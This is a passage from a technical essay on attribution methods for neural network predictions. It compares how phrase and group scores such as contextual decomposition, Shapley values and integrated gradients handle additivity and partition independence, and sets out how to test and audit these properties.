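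Murdoch and colleagues tested the method on an LSTM that classified film reviews with 87.2 percent accuracy. In their dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), people had labeled phrases as well as whole reviews. The test used phrases that made up one to two thirds of a review and had the opposite sentiment to the full review. The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures from 0 to 1 how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones.

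| Method | Phrase score | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | direct | 0.74 |
| Gradient times input | sum over words | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | direct | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | sum over words | 0.33 |
| Cell decomposition (an earlier LSTM method) | sum over words | 0 |

Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87 percent of the positive phrases. Additivity cannot fully explain this, since the additive gradient scores did slightly better than leave-one-out, which is not additive. The test also favors scores that measure the effect of a phrase on its own, because the labels describe the phrase's sentiment and not its role in the review.

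A second experiment supports the claim that models combine words as people do. Murdoch and colleagues subtracted the scores of the negation and of the words it negates from the score of the whole phrase. The remainders clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from ones like "isn't very interesting". The LSTM had evidently learned something about negation beyond the effects of single words.

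### The same phrase in other sentences

*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* turns the critics' argument into two requirements. One of them, non-additivity, is that a phrase's score should not be the sum of its words' scores. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the sum is correct for a network that only adds up a value for each word. The critics' argument only supports requiring that the phrase's score be able to differ from the sum.

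The other requirement, context independence, is that a phrase should have the same score in every sentence. The reasoning is that the extra effect of combining two phrases is the score of the whole minus the scores of the parts. This difference is only meaningful if each part's score excludes the influence of the other.

Context independence is different from partition independence, which concerns a single sentence grouped in different ways. Contextual decomposition is partition independent because it puts everything outside the phrase into γ without dividing it. But it is not context independent, because its rule for activation functions uses γ. For example, if the phrase contributes 1 to a ReLU neuron without a bias, it gets 1 when the rest of the sentence contributes 0, but only 1/2 when the rest contributes −1.

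The paper instead defines a phrase's importance as an average over texts x that contain the phrase p:

φ(p) = average of [ s(x) − s(x without p) ],

where s is the model's score. Long phrases rarely occur more than once in a dataset, so the algorithms approximate this average. They keep the sentence but replace the ten words nearest the phrase with samples from a language model, and do this 20 times. Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) then masks the phrase in each version and averages the change in the output. Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD) applies the same idea to the activation functions in contextual decomposition.

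How far such scores depart from additivity depends on the contexts the language model samples as well as on the network under study. In the small network above, suppose that "not" appears in a fraction q of the contexts sampled for "good", that "good" appears in a fraction r of those sampled for "not", and that all other sampled words are neutral. The scores are 1 − 2q for "good", −2r for "not" and −1 for "not good". If q and r are both 0.1, the words' scores sum to 0.6, far from −1. If both are 1/2, the words score 0 and −1, which sum to −1. These are the Banzhaf values, which for a pair of inputs add up to the pair's score.

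The paper compared phrase scores with the human labels in SST. The table gives the correlations for a BERT transformer and an LSTM.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| SCD | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| GradSHAP | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Model run on the phrase alone | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Masking the phrase in its sentence | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 |

GradSHAP, which combines integrated gradients with SHAP, is additive. It did better on both models than contextual decomposition and simple masking, neither of which is additive. SOC differs from simple masking only in its sampled contexts, so the sampling probably explains SOC's advantage better than non-additivity does. People also preferred SOC to GradSHAP when they ranked explanations by how much they would trust the BERT model after seeing them, but this is evidence of how persuasive the explanations are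 rather than how accurate.

Context independence also changes what is being explained. A share of an output concerns one sentence, whereas the paper's scores indicate what a phrase usually does. The paper acknowledges that these scores are closer to global explanations, which describe a model's average behavior.

### Integrated directional gradients

*Integrated Directional Gradients* (Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese, 2021) starts from eight axioms for group scores. Four resemble conditions on well-behaved games: no score is negative, the empty group scores 0, a group never scores less than a smaller group inside it, and two non-overlapping groups combined score at least the sum of their individual scores. The other four are symmetry, implementation invariance and two sensitivity conditions, one of which requires that an input with no effect score 0 and add nothing to the score of any group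 it joins.

The axiom about sums allows a phrase's score to be greater than the sum of its words' scores, but never less. This is a poor fit for redundant inputs. If either of two words is enough to produce an output of 1, each word alone has an effect of 1, and the pair also has an effect of 1 rather than 2.

The method needs a family of meaningful groups. Sikdar and colleagues take these from a parse tree, which shows how words combine into phrases, and extend the tree downward to tokens and the coordinates of their embeddings. For each group, the method measures how fast the output changes in the direction the group's inputs move, averaged along the straight line from the baseline to the input. It then divides the absolute value of each group's average by the total across all groups to get the group's "dividend", which is meant to measure the interaction among its members. A group's score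 is the sum of its own dividend and those of all the groups inside it.

These dividends do not measure interactions. Written out, the average rate of change for a group S is

IDG(S) = Σ IG(i) / d(S), summed over the inputs i in S,

where IG(i) is the integrated gradient of input i and d(S) is the distance that the group's inputs move. This is the group's additive share divided by a distance. For the function x₁ + x₂, with both inputs going from 0 to 1, it equals 1 for each input and 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 for the pair. The dividends are then 0.29, 0.29 and 0.41, so 41 percent of the total goes to the interaction of two inputs that do not interact.

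The axiom about inputs with no effect also fails, although the paper offers a proof of it. For f = x₁, which ignores a second input, input 1 scores 0.59, input 2 scores 0 and the pair scores 1, so adding the ignored input to the group raises its score by 0.41. The proof assumes that adding such an input leaves the rate of change the same, but the input increases the distance in the denominator. Even if the rate were unchanged, the pair would have a positive dividend.

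In the paper's main example, the scores are almost exactly additive. For the review "Frenetic but not really funny.", the words "Frenetic" and "but" score 0.269 and 0.137, which sum to 0.406, and the phrase "Frenetic but" scores 0.407. The scores of the words in "not really funny" sum to 0.453, and the phrase scores 0.454. Each token has 768 coordinates, and their dividends account for nearly all of the total.

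Sikdar and colleagues report no quantitative comparison with other methods, because they distrust tests that run a model on altered inputs. In their examples, colors mark phrases as supporting or opposing the prediction, and the colors change as expected when a positive phrase becomes part of a negative sentence. But the color depends on the sign of IDG(S), which is the sign of the summed integrated gradients, so the examples suggest, if anything, that an additive score can reflect negation.

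### Models that explain themselves with groups

A more formal case for groups comes from You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*. They study self-attributing networks, whose output is a sum of contributions that the network computes from separate groups of inputs. They ask how well such contributions can reproduce a target function when only some inputs are present. The insertion error for a set S is

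| v(S) − v(∅) − Σ α(G) |, with the sum over all groups G inside S,

where v is the target's masked output and α(G) is the contribution of group G. The total error adds this up over every possible set S.

The paper proves a lower bound on the total error when every group is a single input and the target is a sum of two products that share some inputs. The smallest such target is x₁·x₂ + x₂·x₃. If the inputs contribute a₁, a₂ and a₃, the errors for the sets {2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3} are

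|a₂| + |a₁ + a₃| + |2 − a₁ − a₂ − a₃| ≥ 2,

since the three expressions inside the bars sum to 2. No choice of contributions can bring the total error below 2. With the groups {1,2} and {2,3}, each contributing 1, the error is 0 for every set. In general, a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups for zero error.

The lower bound assumes inputs that are either 0 or 1, and gives every set of present inputs the same weight. You and colleagues compute it by linear programming and conjecture, based on calculations for up to 20 inputs, that the error grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The result for groups is also limited, since a polynomial in n inputs can have up to 2ⁿ terms and might need as many groups.

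The theorem concerns whether one fixed set of contributions can predict the output for every combination of inputs, which is much more than additive shares are meant to do. For the three-input AND, the single-input contributions that minimize insertion error are 0, 0 and 0, and their total error is 1. The Shapley values, 1/3 each, have a total error of 3, but they add up to the full output of 1, while the zeros account for none of it.

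The groups with zero error, {1,2} and {2,3}, also share input 2, so they do not form a partition. Their contributions are the function's interactions, I({1,2}) = 1 and I({2,3}) = 1. The theorem is therefore a better argument for listing interactions than for giving each phrase a single non-additive score.

In an experiment, You and colleagues converted an image classifier into a sum over at most 20 learned groups, each containing a fifth of the image. The converted classifier's error rate on ImageNet-S was 26.7 percent, compared with 30.6 percent for the best alternative and 9.7 percent for the original. Most of the alternatives used one group of the same size, so the result supports using several groups rather than one, but the experiment did not test single inputs.

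### What each kind of score gives up

Defenders of additivity can reply that the two sides are answering different questions. Additive shares divide one output among its inputs, so they should give the same total however someone groups them, like the items in a budget. A phrase score measures what the phrase does alone, or what changes without it, and the scores for several phrases need not add up.

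By the equivalence result, a complete score is partition independent exactly when it is additive. If a complete score is not additive, a group's score can therefore change when other inputs are regrouped. A score that is not additive can be partition independent only if it is not complete.

| Score | Complete | Partition independent |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | no | yes |
| SOC and SCD | no | yes |
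| Integrated directional gradients | no | no |
| Shapley value of the merged game | yes | no |

Integrated directional gradients give the full set of inputs a score of 1, but the scores of the groups in a partition generally sum to less than 1. For x₁ + x₂ + x₃, suppose the family consists of the single inputs, the pair {1,2} and the full set. The pair scores 0.56 and input 3 scores 0.16, which leaves 0.28 for the full set's own dividend. Without the pair in the family, input 3 would score 0.21, so its score depends on whether the parse tree joins the other two inputs.

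Giving up completeness is reasonable when testing whether a model treats "not good" as negative, but it is a problem when reporting that a document accounted for 40 percent of an output, because the percentages for all the documents might not sum to 100.

### A table of interactions

A third option is to report the interactions instead of combining them into one number per group. The effect of a group alone is the sum of all the interactions inside it. When two groups merge, the effect of the new group alone is the sum of the two groups' separate effects plus the interactions that have members in both groups and none elsewhere.

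The small network has three nonzero interactions: 1 for "good", 1 for "funny" and −2 for "not" with "good". On their own, "not" has an effect of 0 and "good" has an effect of 1. Merging them adds their interaction of −2, so "not good" has an effect of −1. Merging this phrase with "funny" adds only the effect of "funny", which is 1, so the whole text has an effect of 0. A reader can see that "good" is positive, that "not good" is negative and that the interaction between the two words causes the change.

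The entries in this table do not depend on the partition and sum to the change in output, but the groups' own effects are not additive. This is consistent with the equivalence result, which applies to rules that assign every part of the output to an individual group, whereas this table also has entries that belong to several groups jointly. For the AND with inputs 1 and 2 merged into a word, the word and input 3 each have an own effect of 0, and the entry between them is 1.

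Unlike sums of Shapley values, the table's results also do not depend on the choice of the smallest units. An analyst who masks whole words gets the same own effect for each word as one who starts from tokens and adds up the interactions inside each word. The entries between words also agree.

Kępczyński and Skibski (2026), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, show that many group scores are weighted sums of the same interactions. The weight of I(T) depends on t, the number of inputs in T, and q, the number of those inputs that belong to the group. The table lists the weights when q is at least 1. The effect of removal has the same form, though it is not among their examples.

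| Score of a group | Weight of I(T) | Inputs 1 and 2 of the AND |
|---|---|---|
| Own effect | 1 if q = t, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Union Shapley value | 1/t | 1/3 |
| Shapley value of the merged group | 1/(t − q + 1) | 1/2 |
| Sum of Shapley values | q/t | 2/3 |
| Effect of removal | 1 | 1 |

Five analysts could therefore agree on every interaction in the network and still give the same pair of inputs five different scores. They would disagree only about how much of a joint effect to credit to a group that contains some of the inputs producing it.

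The Union Shapley value is Kępczyński and Skibski's own proposal. It removes the members of a group one at a time and adds up the Shapley value that each has just before it is removed. In the AND, the first input removed has a value of 1/3. The output is then always 0, so the next input has a value of 0.

The motivating example for the Union Shapley value has four players. Players 1 and 2 together produce one unit of a good, and players 3 and 4 together produce another. The sum of Shapley values and the Shapley value of the merged group are both 1 for the pair {1,2} and for the pair {1,3}. But removing players 1 and 3 stops all production, while removing players 1 and 2 stops only half of it. The Union Shapley value reflects this difference, giving 1/2 to {1,2} and 1 to {1,3}.

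For two players, the sum of their Shapley values equals their Union Shapley value plus their Intersection Shapley value, which measures what they share. In another of the paper's examples, two players have Shapley values of 12 each, and their total of 24 consists of a union value of 16 and an intersection value of 8. An analyst could report the additive total and note how much of it the two inputs produce jointly.

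Kępczyński and Skibski also separate scores for a group's total worth from scores for its synergy. If a network only adds up its inputs, a group's worth is the sum of its members' effects and its synergy is 0. The critics of additivity use both kinds of score. Contextual decomposition's score for the phrase "isn't a bad film" measures worth, and subtracting the scores of the phrase's parts from it gives a measure of synergy.

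### Scores for redundant inputs

Some recent scores depart from additivity to avoid counting the same information twice, rather than to capture what a phrase means. In *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a score for groups of correlated features, such as duplicated sensors. For each record in a dataset, the method multiplies a feature's deviation from its typical value by the output's deviation. The feature's score is the sum of the positive products divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the products, so it lies between 0 and 1. For a group, the method pools the products of all its members before calculating this fraction.

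Pooling makes the group's score a weighted average of its members' scores. If two features score 0.8 and 0.6 and have equal weight, the group scores 0.7. A duplicated sensor therefore cannot raise its group's score. But an average of separate scores can't show that two features matter only in combination, which was the original reason for rejecting additivity.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* scores each piece of a prompt by how much information it adds about the next token when the rest of the prompt is known. It then divides each score by the total. If a prompt contains two exact copies of an instruction, both score 0, because neither adds information once the other is known. If the two copies were scored as one unit, they could receive all the credit.

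The paper motivates the score with a story in which two people give the same directions to a café, and argues that the first person should get most of the credit, but its formula gives none to either. It also states that adding redundant material leaves the scores of the original pieces unchanged. This is false when the added piece is a copy of an important instruction, because the original's score then falls to 0. A table of interactions avoids this problem because each copy keeps its own effect, and a negative interaction between the two marks the overlap.

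### Shortening the table

The table's main drawback is its size. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ masked outputs, so a 30-word text requires more than a billion runs of the model, and few readers could use a table that long.

One remedy is to allow only interactions among at most ℓ inputs. With 30 inputs and ℓ = 2, there are 30 single effects and 435 pairs. Interaction indices are methods for assigning any larger interactions to these smaller sets. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, compare several. The Shapley interaction index is not complete for ℓ above 1, because the values for single inputs already sum to the whole output and the values for pairs are added to that. The Shapley-Taylor index is complete, but it assigns all the larger interactions to sets of exactly ℓ inputs.

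Faith-Shap uses a weighted regression to find a short table whose sums match the masked outputs as closely as possible. It is the only index from such regressions that satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and the condition that inputs without effect get zero. With ℓ = 1 it gives the Shapley values. The regression can also estimate the table from a sample of masked outputs.

A table of only single inputs and pairs can distort the AND because it cannot represent the AND's only interaction, which involves three inputs.

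| Table | Each single input | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interactions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor, ℓ = 2 | 0 | 1/3 | not included |
| Faith-Shap, ℓ = 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | not included |

Both short tables sum to 1, but they contain nonzero effects for pairs that have none. They are also no longer partition independent. In the Faith-Shap table, the word made of inputs 1 and 2 has an own effect of 1/2 − 1/6 − 1/6 = 1/6, and input 3 has an own effect of −1/6. If the analyst merges inputs 1 and 2 before computing the table, only two units remain, so the table is exact and both own effects are 0.

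Another approach uses what is known about the model's structure. Gevaert and Saeys write a model as a sum of functions, one for each set of inputs, by applying the rule of alternating signs to functions instead of numbers. If the model is a sum of functions of one or two inputs, the terms for larger sets are all 0 and the short table omits nothing. They also prove that every decomposition that meets their definition corresponds to some way of removing inputs, so the table still depends on the baseline, though not on the partition.

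An analyst who cares about only a few groups can avoid these approximations by masking whole groups. With k groups, running the network on all 2ᵏ combinations of masked and unmasked groups gives each group's own effect and every interaction between groups exactly. A translation system whose two groups are the source text and the words already generated needs four runs for each generated word.

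## How to test an attribution method for these properties

If a method has a published formula, a proof can settle whether its shares are additive. One small counterexample is enough to show that a method lacks a property, and an audit of a real model measures how much the failure matters.

### Proof by induction

Yang and colleagues used induction over a transformer's operations to show that every hidden state in the frozen network is a linear function of the inputs and biases. A similar induction can show that an attribution method has both properties. The analyst first checks that, when two groups merge, the merged group's component of each embedding is the sum of the two earlier components and all other components stay the same. This holds if each embedding is assigned entirely to its own group. The analyst then checks that each operation in the network preserves this property. If they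 all do, the output's components also have it.

Linear maps pass because W(a + b) = Wa + Wb, and adding two hidden states passes for a similar reason. Multiplying all components by the same factor also passes if merging groups doesn't change the factor. Attention weights and normalization scales recorded from the ordinary run meet this condition. The slope in the signed rule for biases also meets it, because the slope depends only on a neuron's total value and its bias part.

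Other operations fail. Suppose three inputs contribute 5, −2 and −1 to a neuron, and the analyst merges the first two into a group that contributes 3.

| Operation | Inputs 1 and 2, scored separately | Inputs 1 and 2, merged | Input 3, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 4 | 20 − 8 = 12 | 12 | −4, −4 |
| Take absolute values | 5 + 2 = 7 | 3 | 1, 1 |
| Apply ReLU to each component | 5 + 0 = 5 | 3 | 0, 0 |
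| Use the maximum over the group's members | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 | −1, −1 |
| Divide by the number of inputs in the group | 5 − 2 = 3 | 1.5 | −1, −1 |
| Divide by the sum of all absolute values | 5/8 − 2/8 = 3/8 | 3/4 | −1/8, −1/4 |

Vector lengths fail for the same reason as absolute values, which are the lengths of one-coordinate vectors. The failure in the last row is easy to overlook because the method divides every group in a partition by the same number. That number falls from 8 to 4 when the inputs merge, so even input 3's share changes. Dividing by the plain total would avoid this, because the total is 2 in both partitions.

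Products need more care. Suppose the network multiplies u by v, and both are sums of components from several groups. A rule that gives group g only u(g)·v(g) fails, because merging two groups adds the mixed products between them. The following rule passes, since the totals u and v act as shared factors:

share of g = ½ · [u(g) · v + u · v(g)].

In the earlier LSTM example, the gate was 0.7, with 0.5 from word 1, and the new information was 0.5, with 0.4 from word 2. This rule gives 0.125 to word 1 and 0.14 to word 2. If the analyst scores the two words as a phrase, the rule gives the phrase 0.265, the sum of their separate scores.

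A failed step does not prove that the whole method fails, because a later layer might ignore the affected coordinate. To prove that the method fails, the analyst needs a counterexample. A successful proof covers only the formula, and a program that implements it may still take absolute values before returning the scores.

### A small counterexample

The three-input AND is a good first test because all three of its inputs interact, and merging can change Shapley values only when at least three inputs interact. The table shows the scores of six methods as the inputs merge. The "group alone" score of S is v(S) − v(∅), the effect of the group when everything else is absent.

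| Method | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1,2}, {3} | {1,2,3} | Complete | Group additive | Partition independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Group alone | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | yes | no | no |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | no | one merger at a time | no |
| Gradient times input | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 3 | no | yes | yes |
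| Integrated gradients | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |

Each "no" follows from the numbers in its row. The "yes" entries rely on the definitions and proofs given earlier, because a result on one network cannot show that a property holds for all networks.

The group-alone score shows why the test should continue until all inputs are in one group. Merging inputs 1 and 2 doesn't reveal the failure, because the pair and each of its members score 0. The failure appears only when input 3 is added and the score rises to 1.

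A method can also pass because the test network is too simple. For x₁·x₂ + x₃, with all inputs equal to 1, the Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Merging inputs 1 and 2 gives 1 and 1, so the Shapley value appears to have both properties. Nearly linear networks are even less useful. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers methods that are complete and linear and give zero to irrelevant inputs. It proves that, under a continuity condition, all such methods stay close to gradient times input if the network's gradient changes little. On the AND, which is far from linear, integrated gradients gives each input only a third of what gradient times input gives.

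A method that takes absolute values can pass the AND test because all the contributions in the AND are positive. Such a method fails on the function 5x₁ − 2x₂ − x₃, as in the table of operations above.

The analyst must also decide how to score a group directly, and the test result can depend on that choice. Taimeskhanov and Garreau describe an attribution that holds one input at its actual value and averages the output over all values of the others between 0 and 1. Applied to the AND, it gives each input ½ · ½ = 1/4. Suppose inputs 1 and 2 form a group. If the analyst still averages over them separately when scoring input 3, input 3 still gets 1/4. If they must share a single value s, the average is that of s², and input 3 gets 1/3. The pair gets 1/2 either way, so only the second version violates partition independence in this test.

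Checking a list of properties within each partition will not reveal whether a method's scores depend on the choice of partition. Naudot and colleagues prove that leave-one-out scores, Shapley values, Banzhaf values and Owen values satisfy the same principles for groups as for single inputs, but merging inputs still changes input 3's Shapley value in the AND example.

Passing the test also doesn't show that the scores are informative. Naudot and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs 1 if input 1 is present alone or if inputs 2 and 3 are present without input 1, and 0 otherwise. All three Shapley values are 0 and remain 0 under every partition, so they pass the test, but they give no information about how the inputs affect the output.

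### Auditing a real model

For a full-sized model, an analyst usually wants to know how large the changes are. The following procedure measures them:

1. Fix the input, the baseline and the output to explain, such as one token's logit. Record v(N) and v(∅).
2. Choose a partition P and compute a score a(g; P) for each group g.
3. Merge two groups, A and B, to get a new partition P′, and score all groups again. Score the merged group directly, because a sum of its members' scores would be additive by construction.
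4. Record the additivity gap, a(A ∪ B; P′) − a(A; P) − a(B; P).
5. For each untouched group g, record the shift, a(g; P′) − a(g; P).
6. For each partition, record the completeness gap, which is v(N) − v(∅) minus the sum of the scores.
7. Repeat with other pairs, with larger groups and with other inputs to the model.

These quantities are linked by an identity:

additivity gap + sum of the shifts = completeness gap of P − completeness gap of P′.

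For the Shapley values of the AND, this is −1/6 + 1/6 = 0 − 0. For the Banzhaf values, it is 0 + 1/4 = 1/4 − 0. If the two sides differ, the calculation contains a mistake. The shifts also need separate entries, because a gain of 0.1 for one group and a loss of 0.1 for another would cancel in the sum.

Merging the pieces of a word tests the most common case, but the gap for Shapley values can be larger when a group has many members. An analyst who plans to report shares for whole documents should therefore test the method by merging all the inputs within each document.

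The analyst has to scale gaps to compare them across inputs. Dividing by v(N) − v(∅) expresses each gap as a fraction of the change in output, but this fails when positive and negative contributions cancel. In the small network for "not", "good" and "funny", the Shapley values were −1, 0 and 1, which sum to 0. A safer divisor is the sum of the absolute scores in P, which is 2 here. The analyst should use the same divisor for both partitions, because a new one for P′ would itself change the scaled scores.

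### Sampling error and false alarms

Many programs estimate Shapley values from random orders of the inputs, so scores change a little between runs on the same partition. Suppose a program samples 100 orders of the AND's inputs for each partition. In each order, input 3 gets 1 if it comes last and 0 otherwise. The standard error of its estimated shift is about 0.07, so the true shift of 0.17 is 2.4 standard errors from zero. With 1,000 orders, the standard error falls to 0.02, which makes the shift easy to detect.

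For a real model, the analyst can repeat the audit with different random seeds and calculate the standard error from the spread of the gaps. Scoring P twice shows how much the scores can shift from noise alone. In an audit of 100 mergers, about five gaps will exceed two standard errors by chance. With few groups, it is better to evaluate every combination of present and absent groups than to sample. Ten groups have 1,024 combinations, which is often feasible.

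Methods that don't use sampling still have rounding errors. Zheng and colleagues numerically checked an identity that holds exactly in theory and found an average error below one millionth for groups of up to five inputs. Errors of that size are not evidence against a method.

Larger gaps can also have causes unrelated to the method, commonly a change of baseline. If the program replaces two separate tokens with two placeholders but replaces the merged word with one, the later tokens change position and v(∅) may change too. Even integrated gradients would then seem to depend on the partition, because its shares depend on the baseline. To detect this, the analyst can mask the same tokens under both partitions and check that the outputs are identical.

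Another cause is explaining a probability instead of a logit. Suppose each of three inputs adds 2 to a logit that starts at 0, and the logistic function converts the logit into a probability. On the logit scale, each input has a Shapley value of 2 under every partition. On the probability scale, input 3's value is 0.166 when all inputs are separate and 0.198 when inputs 1 and 2 are merged. This shift is real, but it comes from the logistic function, because the logit is just the sum of the inputs' contributions.

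Uneven sampling can also look like partition dependence. A program that always uses the same number of runs may cover every combination of five words but only a tiny fraction of the combinations of 50 tokens. With integrated gradients, the result depends on the number of points on the line. If the program evaluates the gradient at the start of each step, input 3 of the AND gets 0.285 with 10 steps and 0.328 with 100. Using 10 steps for one partition and 100 for the other would therefore shift the attribution by 0.043, even though the method is partition independent.

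Finally, software may rescale the scores. Quantus, an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes a completeness test that normalizes attributions by their maximum unless the user turns this off. For the AND, this changes the integrated gradients from 1/3 each to 1 each. They then sum to 3, although the output changes by only 1, so a complete method appears to fail.

### Why deletion tests do not measure consistency

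Deletion tests such as AOPC, the measure that Yang and colleagues used, depend only on the ranking of the tokens. If three tokens score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, changing the scores to 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04 leaves the AOPC the same, even though the joint share of the last two tokens falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

Squaring positive scores also preserves their ranking but destroys additivity. Scores of 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 0.5, but their squares add up to 0.13, while the square of 0.5 is 0.25. A method can therefore have a high AOPC and still fail group additivity completely. Conversely, a rule that gives every token an equal share has both properties, but all its scores are tied, so its AOPC is no better than that of deleting tokens at random.

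To test consistency, the analyst has to compare the attribution scores directly. Running the deletion test once with tokens and once with words would not help, because the two runs would delete different pieces of text, and that alone could cause a difference in AOPC.

### Measuring whether inputs belong together

A merge test can show that scores depend on the partition, but not which groups are sensible units. Zheng and colleagues propose measures for judging the groups. They call a group of inputs a coalition and consider it faithful if the network mostly uses its members together.

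Besides the interactions used so far, which they call AND interactions, their method counts OR interactions, which take effect when at least one member is present. In "This movie is boring and disappointing", for instance, either adjective may be enough to signal a negative review. To separate the types, the method writes each masked output as

v(L) = [½ · v(L) + γ(L)] + [½ · v(L) − γ(L)].

It computes AND interactions from the first bracket and OR interactions from the second, choosing the numbers γ(L) to make the total absolute size of all interactions small. In the formulas below, I(T) is the sum of the two effects for T, and J(T) is the sum of their absolute sizes.

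As before, the attribution φ(S) of a coalition S is the sum of (|S| / |T|) · I(T) over all sets T that contain S.

The members' Shapley values also include parts of other interactions. Zheng and colleagues call the difference the conflict:

Σ φ(i) − φ(S) = Σ (|T ∩ S| / |T|) · I(T),

where the first sum covers the members of S and the last covers all sets T that contain some but not all of them.

In the network for "not", "good" and "funny", the coalition "not good" has an attribution of −2, which is the interaction between its words. The conflict is 1, the effect of "good" by itself. They add up to −1, the sum of the Shapley values of "not" and "good".

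Three measures compare these parts. The first, R, concerns one member i. If U = φ(S)/|S| is the member's equal part of the coalition's attribution, then

R(i) = |U| / (|U| + |φ(i) − U|).

For "good", U is −1 and the Shapley value is 0, so R is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For "not", both numbers are −1, so R is 1.

R can be misleading when interactions of opposite sign cancel. R′ avoids this by adding up absolute sizes:

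R′(i) = [Σ J(T)/|T| over all T that contain S] / [Σ J(T)/|T| over all T that contain i].

The last measure, Q, applies the same idea to the coalition as a whole:

Q(S) = [Σ (|S|/|T|) · J(T) over all T that contain S] / [Σ (|T ∩ S|/|T|) · J(T) over all T that overlap S].

If we count only AND interactions, Q for "not good" is 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. A value of 1 means the network never uses only some of the group's members, and 0 means it never uses all of them together.

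Zheng and colleagues first tested the measures on 20 functions, each a weighted sum of products of inputs that are 0 or 1. They trained neural networks to reproduce these functions and then computed the measures for three kinds of coalition. A coalition was faithful if at least one product contained all its members and no product contained only some of them. It was unfaithful if products contained some of its members but never all, and partly faithful if some products contained all its members and others contained only some.

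| Coalition | Average R | Average R′ | Average Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Partly faithful | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
| Unfaithful | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

If the networks had learned the functions perfectly and the method had recovered the products exactly, the first row would contain only ones and the last row only zeros. The experiment therefore shows that the measures work as intended on trained networks, but it is not evidence that faithful coalitions match the units people find meaningful.

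Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the language models BERT-large and LLaMA to classify film reviews from SST-2. They chose ten words in each sentence as inputs. In one review, the phrase "mesmerizing performances" had a Q of 0.743 for BERT-large and 0.746 for LLaMA. In another, they chose "rivaling blair", which splits the film title "blair witch". Its Q was 0.425 for BERT-large, and R was only 0.145 for "rivaling" and 0.250 for "blair".

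The difference is in the expected direction, but two hand-picked phrases are weak evidence. Without the scores of many other word pairs, it is hard to say whether 0.425 is low or 0.743 is high. The method also requires a lot of computation, since even ten inputs need 1,024 masked outputs. Zheng and colleagues worked within the same limit when they applied coalition attributions to KataGo, a Go-playing program, analyzing ten stones at a time.

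A high Q does not mean that merging the coalition is harmless under the Shapley value. The coalition's attribution φ(S) is not the Shapley value of the merged group, and conflicts come from different interactions under the two scores. The table shows how much of an interaction of size 1 each score gives to the group S = {1,2}.

| Members of the interaction | Sum of Shapley values | Coalition attribution | Shapley value of merged group |
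|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The first row is the three-input AND. It causes no conflict in the sense of Zheng and colleagues, and Q is 1, so inputs 1 and 2 are a perfect coalition, but merging them changes the Shapley values by 1/6. The second row is the function x₁·x₃. Its Q is 0, so inputs 1 and 2 are a purely unfaithful coalition, but merging them does not change the Shapley values. An analyst could use Q to choose sensible units, but still needs a merge test to check whether the scores depend on that choice.

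### Evaluation toolkits

Ready-made toolkits check completeness but do not seem to include a merge test. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics*, from around the end of 2022, lists 35 metrics in six categories. Only three are classed as "axiomatic": completeness, a test involving inputs that have no effect, and a test that shifts the input by a constant. Another metric is called "Consistency", but it checks whether data points with the same explanation also receive the same predicted label.

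The closest metrics in the list, such as SensitivityN, compare the sum of the attributions in a set of inputs with the drop in output after removing the set. They test whether the sums predict the effect of removal, so a mismatch isn't evidence that the method is inconsistent. For the AND, for example, integrated gradients gives two inputs a total of 2/3, while removing them lowers the output by 1.

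Captum, a PyTorch library of attribution methods, can return the completeness gap of integrated gradients along with the scores. Its evaluation metrics measure how well attributions predict the effects of changing the input, and how much the attributions vary when the input changes slightly. Its masking methods accept a list that assigns inputs to groups, so an analyst can run an audit by calling the same function with two different lists, but has to write the code to compare the results.

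*Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2022) collects functional tests, each consisting of a dataset, a model and a statement that the explanation should satisfy. The examples include tests of symmetry, interactions and categorical variables in one-hot columns, but none of these merges inputs. Belaid, Bornemann and colleagues (2023) later reported results for 13 algorithms on 11 tests in four categories: fidelity, fragility, stability and stress.

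A merge test would suit this format because checking that "input 3 keeps its score" does not require knowing the correct score. But the benchmark excludes tests for which opposite explanations could both be right, and critics of additivity would probably object to a merge test on those grounds. The benchmark also runs each experiment once, without a fixed random seed, so a small real gap could be hard to distinguish from sampling error.

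Other toolkits would need similar additions. *OpenXAI* (2022) provides eleven metrics for faithfulness, stability and fairness. *XAI-Units* (2025) is the closest to the counterexample approach because it tests attribution methods on handcrafted models and synthetic data. It also accepts new methods and metrics, so adding the three-input AND and a comparison of two partitions should take little work.
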